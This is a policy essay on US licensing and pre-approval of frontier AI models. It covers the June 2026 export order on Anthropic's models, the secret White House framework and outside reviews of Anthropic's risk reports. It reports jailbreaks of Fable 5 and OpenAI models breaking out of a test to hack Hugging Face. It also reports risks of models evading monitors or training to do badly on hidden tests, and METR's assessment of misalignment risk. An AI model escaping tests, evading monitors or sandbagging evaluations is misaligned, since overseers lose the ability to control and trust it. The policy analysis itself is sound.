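A government tester can work quickly once the test exists. The British institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, OpenAI launched the model a few days later, and the institute published its results on December 1. But this was a single test in one field, on a network the institute had already built. A full review would have to cover biology, deception and much else, and someone would have to write down the reasons for the decision, which can take longer than the testing.

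The cost of waiting for approval is disputed. Ball argued for standing permission partly because a lab earns back much of a model's cost in the few months after release. If that period lasts four months, a review of 62 days, the average wait for a BIS licence in 2025, would use up about half of it, while a four-week review would use up less than a quarter.

That calculation assumes that the lab's rivals are not delayed too. If every American lab has to wait four weeks, the gap between one lab's release and the next stays about the same. Most of the loss then falls on users, on investors waiting for their money, and on the labs' position against foreign companies that don't have to wait. The delay harms a lab much more when its competitors avoid it, which can happen if officials review some models faster than others.

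OpenAI has accepted delays of this size voluntarily. It added safety testing to GPT-6 Astra on August 7 and began the release on September 3, 27 days later. After its models broke out of a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs until August 28 or later. It then gave up GPT-6.1 Astra. A company of OpenAI's size could therefore bear a four-week review, but it could not decide when a regulator's review ends, as it can with its own delays.

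A legislature could set a deadline, but it would have to choose what happens when the agency misses it. If the model is automatically approved, an overloaded agency lets through the models it had no time to examine. If the model stays off the market, the deadline does little for the developer. American export law, which has a 90-day limit, takes the second approach.

Starting the review earlier would help, because officials who had followed a model through training would have less to learn at the end. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, point to the FDA, which follows a drug through several stages, and to nuclear plants, which need separate permits before construction and before operation. They support approval regulation, but think its biggest obstacle is the slowness of agency rulemaking.

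### Third Way and its critics

Sexton wants a mandatory review for any lab that releases a frontier model in the US, including an independent evaluation of whether the model is safe to release. Labs could not release a model that failed. Testing would continue after release, officials would publish as much of their reasoning as they could, and agencies with classified information would have a say. He says the government already has a standing veto through executive orders and export controls, so the aim is not to give it one. His review would still let the government block a release, but under written rules.

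Sexton sees two ways to run the approval of each model. CAISI could decide, which would be simple, and it already sits in the same department as BIS and could easily use classified information. But it might be slow, and a White House could pressure it. Or the government could license private auditors, who would be harder for politicians to influence but would depend on fees from the labs they judged. Sexton notes that the two bills in Congress built around such auditors, the FRONTIER Act and the Great American AI Act, do not require anyone to decide, before a model is released, whether to block it.

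Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, opposes any such system. His paper *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* responds to a comment by the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett that AI systems might have to be "proven safe" like drugs. Castro argues that developers work in cycles of months while the FAA takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft, that foreign models would remain available whatever the US government did, and that a permission system would turn technical judgements into political ones.

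The aircraft comparison is weak, because nobody proposes to spend years reviewing a model, and the evidence from testers and from OpenAI's delays suggests a review would take weeks. The foreign-models objection is better, but it applies equally to company licences. Castro would rather fix the insecure software that models exploit. That is sensible, and delaying the spread of a dangerous model by a few months would give people time to do it. He and Sexton agree that Congress should give CAISI more money.

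His most serious worry is about politics. He asks what would have happened in Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War if the government could easily have held up the company's commercial releases. But a company licence would give officials even more power, since they could threaten everything the company does at once. An official who reviews models one at a time can hurt a disfavoured company only by finding fault with a particular model, and a published test makes that harder to fake.

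Like Castro, Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute dislikes pre-approval. He expects it to bring political favouritism and let the industry capture its regulator. Yet in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), he judges that the informal controls that followed the June 2026 export order may be worse than an FDA for AI. An agency like the FDA has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks. Under a process set up by Congress, officials would also have to publish their reasons and let companies appeal. Londoño would still prefer a lighter, industry-led approach, with rules that apply only to significant risks. But if the real alternative to a statute is officials using export-control powers informally, part of his objection supports Sexton's side.

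### Speech and due process

Any American law that makes a company ask permission before releasing a model will end up in court. Castro thinks releasing a model is more like publishing than like selling medicine, and the US has long rejected requiring government approval before people publish. The state can punish defamation and fraud, but generally only after someone has committed them.

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects an AI system's algorithms, which people write and other people read, but probably not its weights. It also probably protects text that a person produces with a model, though not the model as a speaker with its own rights.

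The main precedent is an export-control case. In the 1990s the rules on exporting weapons required a licence for encryption software, and the academic Daniel Bernstein sued because he could not freely publish or teach a program he had written. A district court agreed that software could be speech. As Mark and Scher read the appeal, the judges did not extend this to object code, the form of a program that a machine runs, because it instructs a machine and not a person. Weights look more like object code than like an academic paper. But the case ended before the Supreme Court could rule, so it does not bind other courts, and a judge might rule differently when a researcher publishes weights for colleagues to study.

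Even if a court treated a release as speech, a licensing system could survive. American law is strictest about classic prior restraints, where the government forbids a particular publication and must show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Mark and Scher expect that test to apply to a law that classified AI research as secret, but they think a court would treat model approval as an administrative prior restraint, which the government can justify if the procedure is fair.

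Two Supreme Court cases suggest what a fair approval process would require. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Court required a film censorship board to act within a short, fixed time and, if it wanted to ban a film, to go to court itself and prove its case. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court required less for park event permits, because they did not depend on what anyone planned to say. The city needed only adequate standards to guide its officials and effective review by a court. This looser standard has a decent chance of applying to a rule about whether a model can break into computer networks, but not to a rule about which opinions a model may express.

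Congress would also have to pass a new law. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect an agency to have clear authority from Congress before it claims a power of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that agencies cannot base model approval on existing statutes. Sexton's plan to give CAISI the decision would need a new law in any case, since CAISI now tests models only by agreement.

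Mark and Scher worry less about due process, the rule that the government must follow a fair procedure before it takes away someone's liberty or property. They advise lawmakers to spell out what a developer is entitled to and from what moment. If the statute requires the agency to approve any model that passes stated tests, a developer whose model passes has a legal claim to approval and can demand a fair hearing if officials refuse. If the statute only allows the agency to approve a model, the developer's claim is much weaker. Officials would probably prefer the looser wording because they can't list every danger in advance, but it would also give them the kind of discretion that Castro and Londoño fear.

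## The export-control order on Anthropic's models in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government came close to licensing individual AI models. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its two newest models, and dropped the requirement 18 days later, after the company added a safeguard. Congress had passed no law for this purpose, and officials relied on export rules. They acted ten days after President Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing of AI models.

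### A voluntary review and two new models

On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency would decide how capable a model had to be to count as a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The partners would get the model early, so the public might wait longer than 30 days.

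According to the order's text, nothing in that part authorizes a mandatory licence or preclearance for new models. But this disclaimer covers only the section on testing and the framework, and a later clause preserves all powers that agencies already have by law, including export control.

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company set the classifiers to block many harmless requests as well, so that someone who got slightly past them would usually reach nothing dangerous.

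According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours trying to break these safeguards before the launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release. Officials disagreed, and Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports that they had told Anthropic the launch would be the first test case for the executive order. But the agencies had not yet finished the framework, so neither side could cite a written standard.

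### The letter of June 12

Researchers at Amazon soon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to point out several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that on launch day the head of the British institute's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, said his team had needed only a few hours to find a jailbreak, a way past a model's safeguards, that produced harmful answers to single questions. He also reported substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities.

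On Friday, June 12, officials telephoned Anthropic. A senior administration official told Fox Business that the company did not take the problem seriously and said its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and out of reach. A source close to Anthropic denies there was a retreat and says officials gave no details when they asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

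At 5:21 that afternoon Anthropic received an is-informed letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter, quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required the company to apply for an individual licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" anywhere, until further notice. Breaking the requirement carried criminal and civil penalties. Lutnick wrote that officials feared the models could reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), but he did not describe the evidence.

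The export regulations count anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident as a foreign person, so the letter covered some of Anthropic's own staff in the US. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. That evening it switched both models off for everyone, including the Americans who were still allowed to use them under the letter. Its other models stayed available.

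The Commerce Department sends is-informed letters fairly regularly. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) explains that they usually require chip companies to get a licence before selling to particular Chinese buyers, often ahead of public rules. The letter to Anthropic covered several billion people. Commerce also sent it without the review that the State, Defense and Energy departments can give ordinary licence applications. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no such review was required.

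### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick cited two legal provisions. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military intelligence services in certain countries. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the 2018 power before.

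Neither provision fits the letter well. The regulation concerns a short list of countries, while the letter covered Canadians and Britons as well as Russians. The statute sets out an interagency and public-notice process for identifying such technologies, and on June 18 four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask whether the department had followed it. They also asked for the factual basis of the military-intelligence finding (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

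A more basic difficulty is whether letting a foreigner use a hosted model counts as an export at all. If a company in the US releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, the regulations treat the release as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. An American firm that gives controlled designs to a visiting French engineer may need the same licence as if it had sent them to France.

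The next question is whether using Fable involves a "release" of technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a Fable user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never sees the weights, the model's design or its source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not in itself a release, because it reveals nothing. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau took the view that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that these opinions are still on the BIS website, and that Congress is considering a Remote Access Security Act to give the bureau power over remote access. The bill would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

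The government's most promising reply is that a foreign lab could use distillation, training its own model on the original's answers, so access might amount to a slow transfer of the technology. Anthropic has itself accused foreign labs, including DeepSeek, of doing this. The Harvard essay responds with an analogy to object code, which the rules on deemed exports expressly exclude even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from it. The analogy is good, but a court that accepted evidence of large-scale distillation might not find it decisive.

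The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another route, treating a model's individual answer as controlled technology if someone needs the information in it to build a controlled item. But Lutnick's letter covered the models, regardless of what they produced.

The government would have a much stronger case with employees who handle the weights, since giving someone the weights probably does count as a release. Yet Anthropic's foreign employees were among the first people Lutnick exempted.

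Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated, but a customer, Legion LegalTech, challenged it. Legion had built its platform on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada. It sued in federal court in Washington on June 23, asking the judge to vacate the order, The Next Web (2026) reports. Legion based its case partly on its contractual right to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that the department had exceeded its statutory powers and that the model and its answers count as informational materials, which one of the main sanctions laws protects. The government lifted the controls a week later, so an injunction would have had little left to stop, and no court appears to have ruled on the order by early December 2026.

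### What changed in 18 days

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes another letter from Lutnick to Anthropic, dated June 26. In it, he found that the company had made significant progress and that, after an evaluation of "diversion risks", appropriate safeguards were in place. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organizations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 stayed under the original restriction until June 30, when the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models.

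| 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9–12 | Public | A few Glasswing partners |
| June 12–26 | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| June 26–30 | Off for everyone | Listed organizations could regain access |
| From July 1 | Public, worldwide | Approved US organizations, with wider access under discussion |

Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, became available again first. This makes sense if officials were judging the customers as well as the product, because they knew who would have Mythos 5 and could not know who would have Fable 5. The exemption was in effect a deployment approval. After June 30, Anthropic no longer needed a licence but was still coordinating with the government on which further partners could have Mythos 5.

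The main technical change was a new classifier. Anthropic reports that it blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Although the system is voluntary, Lutnick described his department's role as approval. Announcing the end of the controls, he wrote that the department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

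CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's testers did not think the original safeguards were weak, which makes it harder to see why the models had to go offline while Anthropic improved them. CAISI's assessment would be more useful if it were public.

In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could also find the vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found. Every model Anthropic tried, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. On this evidence, the order denied Chinese users little that they couldn't already get from a Chinese model. But Fox Business reports that Amazon and five other companies had opened up the full hacking abilities of Mythos. That is a much more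 serious claim, and without a published evaluation, outsiders can't tell which account is right.

### OpenAI's limited launch

While Anthropic was negotiating, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked the company to offer the model first to a few partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. CAISI was reviewing the models, and Quartz (2026) cites a report that Sam Altman had discussed the launch with Lutnick that week.

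OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports that the company presented the arrangement as voluntary, although Altman called it "bad news" and said he had planned an open launch. OpenAI also said that such a process should not become the long-term default, according to WCCB Charlotte's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8, so the restriction lasted 12 days.

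No statute required this, but OpenAI had just watched the government take a competitor's best models offline. The Center for American Progress argues that the order against Anthropic is an implicit threat to every later developer. Kessler came close to confirming this in July, when a congressman asked whether the government could make the next lab come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the path in the executive order.

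A review that companies join under that threat is voluntary only in form. It still differs from a licensing law, because a developer that released its model without the review would break no rule, and BIS would have to decide whether to send another letter and defend it in court.

### The unpublished August framework

The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the voluntary framework, meeting the order's deadline, but would not disclose its contents or say who had seen it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). The next day officials presented it to a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. They did not let anyone scan or photograph the document, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), so the companies have been working largely from memory.

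Public details of the framework come from people who attended. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. Officials from several offices would review a model for up to 30 days. They want a version close to the one the company plans to release, which should make the results more relevant but leaves less time to fix any problems they find. During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and the developer's employees would have limited access.

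The limit on employees is unusual because a developer would largely stop using its own model for a month. But the limit applies only to models that a company chooses to submit, and a company that wanted to keep using a new model internally would have a reason to submit it late.

The framework excludes models with downloadable weights and disclaims any restriction on them after release. It therefore omits the cases where review before release matters most. One explanation is that a voluntary American process can't do much about Chinese labs. Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework was never going to be the right tool for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. But this doesn't explain why it also excludes open models from American companies.

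Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that open-model companies might gain a competitive advantage by avoiding the review, but might also lose customers who prefer a product that the government appears to have approved. Some of these companies do not know whether they could submit a model.

The thresholds are classified under the executive order, and there is a decent argument for this. A published list of hacking tests would show adversaries what worries American officials, and developers could train their models to do badly on those tests. One person described the definition of a covered model to Axios as the government telling companies that they know when they are making one, but a company can ask whether its model is covered. There is no similar reason to keep the procedure secret, because knowing which office to contact,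 how long officials may take or what happens when they object would not help a company evade a test.

Companies have used the framework anyway. Altman called the review of GPT-6 Astra a "productive process" (Axios, *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). In September, more than two dozen organizations from the left and right asked for the framework's text (Gold, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, 2026). Democrats in Congress were still pressing for it in October (Gold, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, 2026). The White House had not published it by October 13, when Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, listed its gaps in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026). There was no sign of a release by early December.

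### Security and political discretion

The government had good grounds for concern in June. Anthropic believes Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 is the same underlying model, so only its safeguards kept those abilities from the public, and the British testers had gotten partway through them within hours. Mayer Brown doubts the letter's legal basis but thinks the fear about foreign military intelligence has a factual basis in the public record. The Center for American Progress, a harsh critic of the administration, concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Officials also had good reason to keep the jailbreak secret until Anthropic had fixed it.

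Officials never explained how serious a bypass has to be before they act, or why they issued an immediate order instead of setting a deadline for repairs. Keeping the bypass technique secret does not justify withholding the standard for acting on it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions within two days.

Some of the officials' explanations were about Anthropic and had little to do with the model. They complained to Fox Business of the company's "recklessness" and of a lack of trust, and said it could have avoided the controls by engaging more deeply. A company licence could set deadlines for responding to warnings, and an official could check whether the developer had met them. The Commerce Department instead expressed its dissatisfaction with the company by restricting two of its products.

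The suspicion of favouritism comes partly from Anthropic's legal fight with the Defense Department over limits on military use of its models. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the fight had been going on since early in the year, and that in August a federal judge called the Pentagon's measures "illegal and baseless". Just Security notes that it was unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic's models. Personal relations may also have affected the talks. The Next Web (2026) reports that Amodei took a hands-off role, which people close to the discussions said helped reduce friction.

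The treatment of OpenAI is the best comparison, and it gives mixed evidence on whether the administration mainly wanted to punish Anthropic. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI and the administration regarded GPT-5.6 as about as capable as Mythos 5. OpenAI received a request and could still serve some customers, while Anthropic received an order with criminal penalties and lost both models entirely. But Anthropic had already launched and OpenAI had not, which explains much of the difference. And if the administration's main aim was to punish Anthropic, it had little reason to restrict OpenAI, with which it was on better terms.

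Deliberate bias is therefore unproven. The stronger criticism is that without published criteria, lists of partners or reasons, outsiders could not easily detect bias, and an honest official could not prove that a decision was fair. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving one political party early access to a powerful model as a "trusted partner" and refusing the other, or blocking a company while approving a rival in which the president's family has invested. There is no evidence that either has happened.

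Independent testers could provide some reassurance. Kessler pointed to CAISI's assessments of models and said the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reports that by November the center had been renamed CAISSI and officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. This reporting arrangement makes it harder for the center's tests to act as a check on the people who make the decisions.

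### What a licensing law would inherit

Some of the problems in June would arise under any model-specific permission, however carefully Congress wrote it. The most important is that approval can be out of date within days. Almost as soon as the model was public, Amazon's researchers found a bypass that testers had missed in thousands of hours of work. Anthropic thinks no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so a regulator that withdrew approval after every successful jailbreak would eventually withdraw every approval.

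A regulator that approves models therefore needs to state how much failure it will tolerate. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, are drafting one possible scale, which would rate a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. Companies should not be the only ones writing that scale, but its criteria are sensible. The Amazon technique would score low on added ability according to Anthropic's evidence, but high according to the account in Fox Business.

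Any approval would also have to specify which safeguards it covers. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model but posed different risks, so approving the model alone would have resolved little. If permission depends on who the users are, the developer needs a way to identify them before the rule takes effect. Anthropic had no way to do this on June 12, so an order aimed at foreigners resulted in a worldwide shutdown.

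Any sudden withdrawal will hurt customers who have done nothing wrong, as it hurt Legion. Narrow permissions limit the damage. Anthropic, for example, kept selling all its other models. A law could reduce the damage further by giving customers notice, except in emergencies, or by letting hospitals and power companies keep using a restricted model for defence while the developer repairs it.

Other defects came from the export rules and from haste. A domestic licensing law would not need to sort users by nationality, and it could require officials to publish the test for restoring access. Anthropic supports letting the government block unsafe releases if Congress sets a transparent and fair process. The Center for American Progress would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override.

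BIS could fix part of this without Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau publish the technical characteristics that concern it, using a control-list category for newly identified items. Every developer would then face the same threshold, and BIS would have less room to single out one company. Kessler does not seem inclined to do this. He told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Such a rule would still depend on the doubtful claim that using a model is an export, and it would not directly limit what a developer could offer to Americans.

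## Compliance programmes: what a trusted company must show

In June 2026 American officials complained that they could not trust Anthropic, but they had no agreed test of whether a developer deserved trust. Export authorities have had one for ordinary exporters for decades. Before letting a company ship sensitive goods for years without seeking approval each time, they usually want to see its compliance programme, which normally includes staff responsible for compliance, checks on customers, records, audits and a procedure for reporting breaches. Licensing AI developers as organizations would require a similar test. By the end of 2026, enough outsiders had examined the leading labs to show how such a test might work.

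### What export authorities ask for

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Compliance Guidelines* set out eight elements of a good programme:

1. Senior managers commit the company to compliance and give the responsible staff enough money and authority.
2. The company works out where its risks lie, for example in certain products, customers or countries.
3. Staff decide whether each export needs a licence, which means classifying the item and screening the recipient.
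4. The company keeps records of its exports.
5. It trains its employees.
6. It audits itself regularly to see whether people follow the procedures.
7. It has a plan for handling violations and correcting what caused them.
8. It keeps the compliance manual up to date.

For most American exporters this is only advice. Specialists at the Bureau of Industry and Security will review a company's written programme free of charge, usually within 30 days, but each company gets only one submission. They review only the document, so a company could get a good review for an excellent manual that its staff never use. An older Bureau list, *Top 10 Key Elements of an Effective Export Management and Compliance Program*, had separate headings for having enough competent staff and for safeguards throughout the supply chain. The current list has no separate heading for either.

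The European Commission published its own recommendation on compliance programmes for dual-use exporters in 2019. Most of its seven elements match the American ones, but it has a separate element for physical and information security, under which the company should keep unauthorized people away from controlled goods and technology. This might be the most important element for an AI developer, which has model weights to guard. The recommendation is not binding, but a company normally needs a compliance programme to get an EU global authorization, so it is a fair guide to what national officials look for.

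Besides a compliance system, Germany requires a company that applies to export listed goods to name a member of its top management, the *Ausfuhrverantwortlicher*, who is personally responsible for export compliance. This manager must organize the work and choose, train and supervise the staff. The rule addresses a common problem in large companies, where a lower-ranking compliance officer objects to a profitable sale and is overruled. A board member can stop the sale, and personal responsibility gives them a reason to do so.

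The distribution licence is the closest American precedent for a company licence that depends on a compliance programme. It let a US company make many shipments to approved foreign distributors and customers without applying each time. By the early 1980s, officials worried that Western computers and electronics were ending up in the Soviet bloc. In 1985 the Commerce Department tightened the rules, requiring licence holders to run internal control systems that included customer screening, record-keeping and audits. The department still gave blanket permission but relied less on its initial vetting of the company.

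The new rules also required the foreign distributors to run their own controls. AI developers have a similar problem, because they often sell access to their models through cloud platforms and other companies' products. Even a careful developer may not know who is using its model through a reseller.

### What British inspectors find

UK inspectors visit holders of open individual and open general export licences, some holders of standard licences who send technology electronically, and firms that arrange arms deals between other countries. The UK government's *Compliance visits explained* sets out when a company can expect a visit, how to prepare and what the inspector looks at.

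An inspector gives one of four grades. A company is "compliant" if all its documents are in order and "generally compliant" if it has made only minor errors, such as typing mistakes. "Not fully compliant" covers repeated minor errors, a serious error in one of several shipments, or quoting the wrong licence when the company held another that allowed the export. A company is "non-compliant" if it has made significant errors, such as exporting goods that the licence doesn't cover or sending goods to a country it doesn't allow.

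| Grade, 2025 | First visits (78) | Routine visits (224) | Repeat visits after a failure (60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 33% | 37% | 63% |
| Generally compliant | 22% | 27% | 15% |
| Not fully compliant | 21% | 19% | 13% |
| Non-compliant | 24% | 18% | 8% |

The UK government carried out 383 checks in 2025, up from 270 in 2024 and 244 in 2023. Of the 362 with a published grade in 2025, 130 (about 36%) fell into the bottom two grades, compared with 43% in 2024 and 32% in 2023. In each year, then, roughly a third or more of the graded checks found problems more serious than clerical errors.

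Inspectors aim to return to a failing company within six to eight months, and most companies have improved by then. But 13 of the 60 revisited in 2025 were still in the bottom two grades, up from 3 of 36 in 2023. Officials sent 66 warning letters to company directors in 2025 and suspended the licences of two exporters for repeated breaches, so a company that breaks the terms of an open licence will most likely get a letter rather than a suspension.

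These figures are a limited guide to exporters in general because the companies inspected were not a random sample. Officials choose whom to visit partly by risk and intelligence, and in 2025 they gave priority to sites that had gone years without an inspection. A change from one year to the next may only mean that they visited different kinds of company. The results also mix holders of open licences with others, and there is no comparison group of companies that had to apply for every sale.

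The bigger limit is that inspectors mostly see the company's own records. These show whether the goods, destinations and paperwork matched the licence at export. They can't show whether a foreign buyer later resold the goods, and a company that deliberately smuggled goods would be unlikely to record them under the licence. A high pass rate is therefore useful evidence of careful administration, but weak evidence that nothing went to the wrong place.

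### The AI counterparts

Most parts of an export programme have a counterpart at an AI developer, and the state laws already make some of them legal duties.

| Element of an export programme | AI counterpart | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Written procedures and risk assessment | Safety framework | The company writes the standard as well as the procedures. |
| Responsible senior manager | An executive who answers for the framework and can stop a release | A launch can be worth far more than a shipment, so the pressure is greater. |
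| Screening of exports and customers | Monitoring how customers, staff and AI agents use the company's models | Models may learn to evade the monitors. |
| Physical and information security | Protection of weights and research secrets | The likely thieves include foreign states. |
| Handling and disclosing violations | Incident reports | Somebody has to notice the incident first. |
| Audits | Outside audit | Few people are qualified, and the developer controls their access. |

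The difficulty in the top row affects all the others. An exporter's manual explains how the company will obey rules that the government wrote, such as the control list and the terms of the licence. A British inspector can check whether the licence covers the destination on a shipping record. An AI developer's safety framework explains how the company will behave, but it also contains the rules, including how dangerous a model must be before they apply.

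AI law has neglected the responsible executive more than any other element of a compliance programme. California requires a large developer's framework to cover internal governance but doesn't make any one executive personally answerable for it. A legislature could easily copy the German rule without any new science.

### Anthropic's own account and its outside reviewers

Evidence that developers follow their frameworks comes partly from their own disclosures. Anthropic regularly assesses the dangers from its own models, and its August 2026 edition, *Risk Report* (2026), covers February to July. According to a cybersecurity blog's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers and retroactively revised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic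 Risk Report*, lists other episodes from the same document. In one, AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. In another, Anthropic trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production training run.

Export authorities would call this voluntary disclosure, and they encourage it. British exporters reported themselves 267 times in 2025. The tax authority, which enforces export law, sent 212 warning letters in response and settled four cases for about £4.3 million in total. Exporters have a reason to come forward, since inspectors might find the breach anyway. An AI developer has less reason, because hardly anyone else could find the breach. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing these episodes, since a developer that published nothing would appear to have a better record. But a safeguard failing for most of a year without anyone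 noticing also weakens the case for relying on internal monitoring.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments several times in 2026. In May, METR (2026) judged that the section on automated research in the February edition did not adequately support its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version, and published its original review alongside an updated one.

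In October, METR reviewed a different section of the August edition, on models that might act against their developer's wishes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said, but they thought this was mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed.

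This is awkward for company licensing, which depends on the assumption that a developer's models are safe because the developer is well run. If Anthropic's models were safe mostly because their capabilities were limited, the company's good record in July is little evidence that its later, more capable models will be safe.

METR got much better access for its next project. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks, from August to October, examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The team studied internal performance data on released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast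 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other labs' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance.

This bears on Anthropic's own safety framework, which has a threshold for AI-accelerated research. In August the company judged the risk in this area to be low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

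The public and private versions of the August document also differed in emphasis. The public version put the gain in research speed from AI at somewhat less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but also said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public sentence was accurate but gave readers less reason for concern than the private text would have, and only someone with both versions could notice the difference. On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current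 ones.

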